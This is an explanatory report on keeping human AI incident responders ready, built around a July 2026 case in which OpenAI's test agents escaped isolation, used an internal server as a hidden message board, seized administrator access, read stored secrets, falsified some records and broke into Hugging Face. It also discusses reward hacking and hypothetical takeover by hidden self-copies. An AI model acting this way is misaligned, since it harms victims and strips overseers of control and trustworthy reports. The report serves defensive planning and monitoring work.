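# Keeping human AI incident responders ready for rare, high-stakes emergencies

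## Why AI emergencies are hard to prepare people for

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or failure causes harm or comes close to it. An AI emergency is an incident so serious and fast-moving that people must act before they fully understand it. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Responders here are all the people with a task in handling such events, from the engineer on call to the executive or official who makes the decisions. Readiness is the ability of the responders now on duty to detect, judge, contain and recover from an emergency in the time available. A company can therefore be unready even if it has a good plan and once employed someone who had been through an emergency.

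US government guidance uses a narrower category, the "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines this as an incident in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. (Agents are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions; the agencies write "super intelligence" where most others write "AI".) The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. A criminal who tricks a model into helping with a weapon causes an AI incident, but not a control incident. Emergency planners have to think about both. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three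 scenarios for the US government, and only one involves an AI system escaping control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and in the third, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

### Who responds

At an AI lab, the first responder is usually whoever is on call when an alert fires, but others soon join. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI described a company-wide response that included regular reports to executives and help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. The company also concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams, including those who study whether models behave as intended. One of its remedies was to clarify decision rights by writing down who may order which action, such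 as shutting a system down, without asking anyone else.

Government officials seldom work on the AI system directly. They receive the report, judge whether the public is in danger and coordinate with other agencies, and it may be unclear which agency leads. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated preparedness unit and a clearer division of duties between departments. A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an official has to argue that there is an emergency before starting to deal with it.

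Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as banks, hospitals and utilities. Their responders are security and IT staff, the managers whose work depends on the system, lawyers and executives. These responders can switch the system off or withdraw its access, but they often need the developer's help to learn why it misbehaved. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece, Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote that many organisations have tested their plans for cyberattacks but not many have updated them for AI incidents. The investment firm In-Q-Tel (IQT, 2026) told a NIST workshop that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. Both claims are practitioners' impressions, and IQT was presenting its own guidebook and exercises.

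Preparation is also hard for organisations that an AI agent attacks, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complained that the federal guidance leaves victims exposed. Under the guidance, AI developers should open channels for reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them. But it is written mainly for the organisation training or testing the agent, and a company under attack may not know for days that the intruder is an AI system, let alone whose it is.

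### The stages of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident management into detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation (removing the threat) and recovery. This sequence stays close to a 2012 NIST guide for ordinary cyber incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced that guide, and it ties incident response to the wider management of cyber risk.

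Suppose a bank's AI agent, which handles invoices, begins to send payments that nobody approved. A monitor or a clerk has to detect the problem. Responders have to verify whether it comes from a software fault, a thief with a stolen password, a careless instruction, or an agent acting on its own. They also have to contain it, which means stopping it from spreading. For a suspect agent, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises responders to revoke its credentials, block its outgoing network traffic, freeze its task queue and take a snapshot of its environment. They should also preserve its logs and stored memory for investigators.

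To remove the threat, the bank's staff must then find whatever the agent left behind, such as a scheduled task, a new account or a second copy of itself. Gruetzemacher insists on finishing this before anyone relaxes containment, because otherwise the incident could start again. Recovery then restores the service. Under the federal guidance, operators should also verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

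In an emergency, responders have to divide the same few minutes between verification and containment, even though these stages are normally described as a sequence. Early containment may halt a lot of legitimate work over a false alarm, but waiting for certainty gives the agent time to spread. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide, and that responders may not reach high confidence quickly even for the most drastic measures, where a mistake would do the most harm. Much of a responder's skill is therefore the ability to act sensibly on incomplete information.

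### What separates an AI emergency from a cyberattack

Ordinary incident response assumes an outsider who attacks a computer system. According to the federal guidance, a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent may also move physical machinery or make financial transactions without authority, and then there is no intruder for the security team to find.

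The agent may also keep finding ways around responders' measures. OpenAI's staff rebuilt a compromised internal service in early July 2026, and two days after the rebuilt version came online, agents had a new way to pass messages through it. Human intruders adapt too, but agents can do so with less human labour. OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction or proceeds linearly.

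Emergencies are also harder to prepare for when they involve many agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the unsanctioned message board in the July incident. Stopping one agent achieves little if it has already passed on what it learned, so responders need a way to halt a whole class of work at once.

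Finally, the system may belong to the organisation that is responding. Its traffic then looks like a colleague's experiment, its credentials are genuine, and shutting it down interrupts work the organisation wants done. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings in which Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that US law and NIST guidance on incidents do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The legal definition begins with events that endanger information "without lawful authority", and a company's own agent has some authority. But the definition also covers breaches of security policy, which a misbehaving agent will often commit. The wording is perhaps less of an obstacle than responders' habit of looking for an outside attacker.

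Published views vary on how far these differences make existing skills obsolete. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for language-model agents, argues that traditional methods are hard to apply directly to these agents. Somani and colleagues call ordinary cyber safeguards essential but say they may not be sufficient. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents do not change the basic rules of intrusion, and that limited access, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as before. An experienced security team therefore starts with much of what it needs. The gaps are more likely to be in judgement, specifically in recognising that the agent itself is the problem and being willing to stop it.

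### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

That judgement is harder because two events that look alike at first may need opposite responses. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems are connected. Accidental loss can happen when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, or when an organisation has depended on AI for so long that its staff have lost the skills to work without it.

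For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic devices that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall. Breaking the connection stops the dangerous dynamics so that staff can investigate. Against an adversary, the paper recommends escalation, in which people take deliberate steps of increasing severity, from isolating one system to cutting networks and, in the extreme, shutting down power. Progressively higher authorities approve each step, and nobody reverses one until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would give a hidden adversary the opening it needs, as in the paper's hypothetical case of one that has stored copies of itself on consumers' devices and waits for the restrictions to lift.

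Each case requires different practice. With a circuit-breaker, the machinery provides most of the speed, and people must know when to trust the automatic stop and how to restart safely. Escalation depends on people making decisions with serious downsides in the right order. The paper offers a conceptual scheme and covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident was much smaller and does not fit clearly into either category. OpenAI's agents evaded controls and coordinated with one another, as an adversary might, but the company says they did so to solve their test problems, not to escape human control. Gruetzemacher allows for overlap between the categories. A responder would probably have to do the same, and treat the system as an adversary until there is evidence that it isn't one.

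### Why experience is a poor teacher here

Firefighters and emergency doctors learn much of their work by doing it. Whether AI responders can do the same depends on how often emergencies happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team faces a serious emergency once every five years on average, at random times. About two in three responders who stay for two years would leave without having seen one (e^(−2/5) ≈ 67%).

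Even that 33% flatters experience as a teacher. To learn from one emergency and use the lesson in the next, the same person must meet two, and the chance of that is about 6%. What matters for readiness, moreover, is who is on duty. If everyone arrives without experience and stays exactly two years, with start dates spread evenly, then on an average day only about 18% of the team has been through an emergency there. Other rates give other figures, on the same assumptions:

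| Average gap between emergencies | Chance of meeting at least one in two years | Chance of meeting two or more | Share of those on duty who have met one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63% | 26% | 37% |
| 5 years | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10 years | 18% | 2% | 9% |

Real emergencies may well come in clusters, since one unrepaired weakness can cause several. At the same average rate, clustering leaves more people with no experience and a few with a lot. The rate could also rise as AI agents become more widely used, and a team that faced an emergency every few months would learn a lot on the job. Smaller incidents and near-misses also give staff practice in reading logs, revoking credentials and waking the right colleague, but much less practice in the decisions that only a grave event forces, such as stopping an expensive project on limited evidence.

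### The case for exercises

Organisations try to fill this gap with rehearsals that range from talk to action. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which responders say what they would do as a fictional incident unfolds. In some exercises, they may also operate real tools, such as the paging system, while the incident remains fictional. In a live drill, they carry out the real actions on real or copied systems. In a red team drill, a team plays the adversary against them, often without warning. The fullest rehearsal is unannounced, takes place on working systems and involves everyone from the on-call engineer to the chief executive. Realism, cost and the risk of breaking something generally increase from the tabletop exercise to the full rehearsal.

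Advocates agree that organisations should hold exercises of some kind. The federal guidance calls for drills and simulations, Wasil and colleagues want regular government drills, and Somani and colleagues ask developers to train their escalation procedures. *SoK* recommends periodic tabletop exercises to shorten the time to containment. Writing about cybersecurity in general, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that checklists and plans are not enough and that realistic exercises can reveal blind spots before an attack does. Much of this support relies on analogies with other fields. Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and the federal guidance builds on established cybersecurity practice.

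Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Responders cannot learn what they need from experience alone.
2. Exercises teach the skills that an emergency demands.
3. Those skills last until the emergency comes.
4. The skills transfer to an event unlike the exercise.
5. Organisations fix what exercises reveal.

If all five premises hold, exercises make an organisation better prepared. The arithmetic above supports the first, as long as serious emergencies stay rare. The following sections test the premises against research on training and the incidents of 2026.

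The premises do not all depend on one another. Teaching, retention and transfer do, because responders must learn a skill, remember it and apply it in a real emergency. A skill learned perfectly in January is no use if it is forgotten by June. Exercises can also improve readiness by revealing problems that the organisation can fix. For example, an exercise may show that nobody on the night shift has permission to halt a model. If the organisation then grants that permission, the benefit remains even after every participant has forgotten the exercise or left.

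## How people responded to the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff noticed their agents misbehaving three times before the break-in at Hugging Face, and each time the agents' work continued or soon restarted. Some of the agents were models in training. Others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended many of the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they shared Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and used it as a message board. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

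| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around Tue 26 May | Went online against the rules | An internal team noticed |
| Sat 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced the alert to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| Sat 4 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which failed | |
| Sun 5 July | | Responders found a serious compromise and took Artifactory offline |
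| Tue 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| Sat 11 to Mon 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday |
| Thu 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| Fri 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| Sun 19 July | Set off an alert at 12:03, then gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
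| Mon 20 July | | The two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident |

Many of the critical moments fell on a weekend, and 4 July was also a public holiday in the United States. The alert of 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The weekend timing may be partly coincidence, since agents run at all hours, the sample is small, and OpenAI restarted the tests on a Tuesday in July. OpenAI has not named weekend staffing as a cause. Still, people on call at a weekend usually have fewer colleagues to consult, which matters if recognising the problem takes specialists from several teams.

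### Warnings before the breach

In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted this. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats the team's response as a decision to let the agents continue and to tell nobody senior. But staff could also have taken the behavior for one more bug, because AI developers are used to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way that its trainers did not intend. OpenAI calls the fight against reward hacking a constant effort and notes that a clever shortcut is sometimes what researchers want.

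To act differently, the team would have needed a rule that unauthorised contact between agents counts as an incident, and a named person to call. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it only began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from the developer's intent) after July.

On 27 June, the on-call staff diagnosed the problem largely correctly. They linked the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. But they advised that the test did not have to stop. Their reasons are not public, but agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look like hacking, and responders can mistake finding the source of an alert for resolving it. The staff apparently did not know that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before.

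Stopping the run would have meant losing some test results. It would have required clear authority to halt a run on suspicion, and a distinction between attacking the test's target, as the agents were assigned to do, and exploring the company's own network, which was outside their task. A short pause might have achieved little by itself, since the agents could have resumed where they left off, but it would have given staff time to inspect Artifactory, which would have been its main benefit. The agents' unauthorised accounts were already there, eight days before responders found evidence of the compromise and two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face.

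The outage late on 4 July prompted a much more vigorous response. On Sunday, responders found signs of administrator-level control, including an unauthorised user and altered settings. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and on Monday OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor. As a repair of a compromised server, this was fast and competent.

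The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and on Tuesday the company let them return to the same kind of test. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. Because the leaders did not know they had closed this channel, they had no reason to watch for its return. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

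Delaying the restart would have required knowledge that already existed in the team that saw the agents in May and among the on-call staff of 27 June. It would also have required someone to ask why agents had attacked the server and whether they would try again. That person could have looked at the old server's storage, which presumably contained the agents' messages, and at the three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server.

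### From the breach to the shutdown

Between the restart and 19 July, nobody at OpenAI had to decide whether to stop the agents, because they received no alert that anything was wrong. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI had another chance to recognise its agents' role on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a tool for security research, had broken into its infrastructure. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's responders had discovered that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of the company's own servers. Yet when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The company could have suspected its own agents only if someone in the conversation had known that they had repeatedly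 got online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI remained unaware of its role for a week after the breach.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The responders had to work out which activity was responsible, and they had no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face. To stop the tests sooner, they would have needed a quick way to halt a whole category of tests before identifying the source, and permission to use it early on a Sunday. By comparison, OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government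 body that tests models, contained a separate incident within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July.

Stopping the agents completely took much longer. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported the main model's family shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of that model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had overlooked. An order to stop a model may therefore take days to carry out fully, because the person giving it does not know where every copy and variant is running.

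OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between the two cases almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and reported that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange a favourite detail. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July, comparing evidence that day could have revealed the connection three days earlier, too late for Hugging Face but in time to prevent the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

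### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face had to respond to a fast intruder without knowing where it came from. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate security signals from noise, and it detected the attack by correlating several signals. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack and begun forensic work before the two teams were in contact.

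The weekend was also a problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions by the agents on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday, together about two-thirds of the campaign's total. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, so an alert that waits from Saturday to Monday is of little use. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before. Weak signals may also have contributed. In a commentary for SANS, a security training institute, Rob T. Lee explains that the agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger escalation.

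Once they had contained the attack, responders had to establish what the agents had touched. They first gave a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models hosted on the providers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says the model helped responders do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and stolen credentials from leaving the company.

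Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run before an incident, but did not blame the existence of safeguards. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders wider use of its models for security work. That could solve the problem for organisations that join in advance, but applying during an attack takes time. In Lee's words, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The experience of outside investigators who later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI gives this view some support. They also ran into the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's model, and could use it properly only after the company had removed them.

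Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. A hospital or small utility might have neither, and would have to arrange access to one beforehand through a security firm or a trusted programme.

Much of the remaining work was familiar, and existing skills evidently carried over quite well. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes the clean-up as a standard incident-response playbook applied on a much larger scale. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, likewise recommends replacing credentials en masse and rebuilding systems from clean copies. But the agents had also created an unfamiliar difficulty by leaving invented text and test code throughout the systems, some of it indistinguishable from real malicious software. According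 to Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because of this. Responders who are used to reconstructing an intruder's every step may have to accept that some of the evidence is meaningless and rebuild without explaining it.

Hugging Face also had some luck. The agents left encryption keys behind, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how responders recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. A more careful attacker would have left less to analyse. Damage to customers was also limited, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to their tests.

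The days of uncertainty could also have been dangerous because, until 20 July, officials judging the incident could hardly have ruled out a foreign attack. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis.

### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to more of its research and connected it to a system that alerts staff. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

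The new rule reverses the default by stopping any test that sets off a severe alert unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody made a sufficient case for stopping it. The rule would probably have required a pause that day if the alert counted as severe, because the on-call staff had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule's effect depends on what people accept as a false positive, since an engineer could still dismiss an alert by deciding that agents in a hacking test are merely doing what the test asks.

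OpenAI is therefore also writing severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and the response each requires. These behaviours include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff saw such coordination in both May and June, and a trigger like this would have required them to escalate it each time. The company is also specifying which teams must join a response, and its new decision rights will set out who can stop a system, approve a restart and notify affected outsiders. Clear authority over restarts could have mattered most on 7 July, when OpenAI made the mistake of resuming the tests.

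The incident's timings give a rough check on the 30-minute limit. A pause half an hour after the alert of 19 July would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that staff would apply the rule to that alert, which came from a different tool than the chain-of-thought monitors OpenAI has tied the rule to. The limit looks less adequate for the events of 11 July, when agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting internal data from its systems. Pausing one test does not contain an incident once hundreds of agents can read a stolen credential.

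For this reason, OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a given type across the company, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the delay, but people would still have to decide when it was safe to restart the tests.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself after the incident, and its researchers had used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting the same behaviour. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. A page also doesn't guarantee action, since the alert of 27 June reached people who understood roughly what was happening.

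### Criticism and the outside investigation

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) collects criticism from experts who work with IANS, a security advisory firm. One of them, Jake Williams, said OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add monitoring to catch further attempts, which he called "nothing short of negligence". Mowshowitz called the failure to pass on the sightings "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture".

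In its summary, OpenAI conceded part of the criticism. It admitted weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them, and wrote that some signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The corresponding sentence in the technical report uses "could have" instead, which Mowshowitz found alarming.

The critics' case is strongest for 5 to 7 July, when responders had found a serious compromise and had time to ask more questions before the restart. It is somewhat weaker for 27 June, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled or how many proved harmless, and warnings are easier to pick out afterwards. During the breach itself, OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, as Forlini notes. Training the on-call staff would not have fixed that, so "response failure" is not quite the right description of the breach.

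Outsiders have limited means of checking this. At OpenAI's invitation, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at the company. They questioned nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and nearly all their evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the intrusion of 19 July. Their report therefore gives an independent account of what the agents did, but little information about the staff's decisions.

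Greenblatt lists several limitations even to the findings about the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught several errors in its work. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records.

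Almost all public information about the human decisions comes from OpenAI, and it does not include the reasoning of the people who made them. More may emerge through the courts or state investigations. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents might explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

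## Recognising an unfamiliar emergency and deciding to stop the system

Responders may let a dangerous system run because they don't notice a problem, or because they notice one and judge it harmless. Both happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Nobody at the company received an alert during the breach at Hugging Face. On 27 June, the on-call staff investigated an alert and saw no need to stop the test.

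These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring could have exposed the breach, but another monitor would have added little on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were scanning the network. The failures also compound. If monitors flag 90% of emergencies and responders stop the system in 70% of those, they will stop it in 63% of all emergencies. Even a perfect monitor would raise that only to 70%.

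### Sensitivity and the threshold for acting

Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. It separates a person's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a real signal from a harmless one, from the person's threshold, which is how much evidence the person needs before acting. (Researchers usually call the threshold the criterion.) Each decision has four possible outcomes, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport security and which apply equally to an AI alert:

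| | Real emergency | Harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Responders stop the system | Hit | False alarm |
| Responders let it run | Miss | Correct rejection |

A lower threshold for stopping the system means fewer misses but more false alarms. Only greater sensitivity, the ability to tell emergencies from harmless events, can reduce both. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An engineer who stops the system in 84% of emergencies and 16% of harmless events has a d′ of about 2. A colleague who stops it in 98% of emergencies and 50% of harmless events also has a d′ of about 2. The colleague is more willing to stop the system but no better at recognising an emergency.

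A responder's sensitivity depends heavily on what they know. The staff on call on 27 June would have found the danger easier to recognise if they had known that agents had just gained administrator access to Artifactory. A written rule about when to pause changes a responder's threshold but not their sensitivity.

### The stopping rule

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an event is a real emergency, F the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of a missed emergency. Assume for now that a stop prevents the whole loss. If responders stop the system, they waste F whenever the event is harmless, so their expected loss is (1 − p)F. If they let it run, their expected loss is pM. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

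pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a needless stop wastes $200,000 in computing and staff time, and a missed emergency costs $50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 200,000/50,200,000, or about 0.4%. Responders should therefore stop the system even if about 250 alerts are false for every one caused by a real emergency.

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.6% chance while reading logs at night. But responders can ask whether they are more than 99.6% sure that the event is harmless, and in an unfamiliar situation they rarely will be. OpenAI now similarly requires staff to pause unless they can conclusively identify a false positive.

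It is optimistic to assume that a stop prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold becomes F/(F + sM). In the example, a late stop that averts a tenth of the damage is justified only above a probability of about 3.8%. A short pause costs less than abandoning a test. If it wastes $5,000 and averts a tenth of the damage, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The pause also gives staff time to find out what is happening.

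The rarer emergencies are, the lower p is at the start. If one alert in 1,000 signals an emergency, p is 0.1% before responders know any details, which is too low to justify the $200,000 stop. They should stop once they find evidence about four times as likely in an emergency as in a harmless event, because that raises p to 0.4%. If a missed emergency and an unnecessary stop cost the same, the evidence would have to be 999 times as likely. Being slow to believe in rare events would be sensible in that case, but it is dangerous when a missed emergency costs so much more than an unnecessary stop.

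### How rarity affects detection

People tend to be slow to believe that a rare event is happening, even when they know that a miss could be fatal. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed the difference to people giving up each search sooner after many correct "no" answers.

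Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses happened because people had seen the target but answered too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects, with targets in 50%, 10% or 2% of the images. Misses rose from 10% to 31% as targets became rarer. But participants who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10% of targets at the lowest frequency.

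Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that in harder searches the effect of rarity persisted even when people could change or had to confirm their answers. Responders investigating an AI alert usually have minutes or hours, so hasty key presses are unlikely to be their main problem. Still, an organisation can, with little effort, have a second person review dismissed alerts the next day so that mistakes can be corrected.

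Radiologists are a closer comparison because they are experts who take their time over each case. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital practice over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

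False alarms moved in the opposite direction, from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, although this difference was not statistically significant. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may have become less sensitive as well as more reluctant to report cancer when cancers were rare. The comparison is imperfect because the session took place in a laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on the answer. But Evans and colleagues point out that one would expect radiologists to try harder with apparently real patients.

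How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people find it. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A responder who handles suspicious activity every week may therefore still overlook a kind that has never occurred before. These percentages do not apply to responders, who read logs and question colleagues instead of scanning pictures.

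Long watches make detection worse. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements, and they caught fewer as time went on. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on this decline in *The vigilance decrement*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that its cause is still in dispute. Some researchers cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* attribute much of the decline to a rising threshold for reporting a signal, which they link to motivation and effort, and less to a loss of sensitivity.

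Clearer instructions and better incentives could correct a drifting threshold, but lost sensitivity calls for shorter shifts. At OpenAI, software now does much of the continuous watching and people respond to pages, so the decline in vigilance is likely to matter more for a deployer's employee who spends all day approving an agent's actions one at a time.

### Objections to a low threshold

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and people stop trusting a system that keeps raising them. Hospitals have long had this problem. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that over 90% of alarms in children's intensive care and over 70% in adult intensive care have no bearing on the patient's safety. It also cites psychology experiments in which people who heard many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly.

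Bonafide, Localio and colleagues examined 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. That is one alarm in 235, close to the 0.4% threshold at which acting every time is the better choice in the invented example. The nurses could hardly have acted on every alarm when there were 21 an hour. Some of their delays may also have been sensible, since a nurse often knows why a particular child's monitor keeps sounding.

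*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study at a Kenyan hospital, repeats a rule of thumb that nurses answer about 90% of alarms if they think the system is 90% reliable, and about 10% if they think it is 10% reliable. This would be a poor strategy for rare emergencies, because if only a tenth of alarms are real and staff cannot tell which, answering a tenth at random misses nine emergencies in ten.

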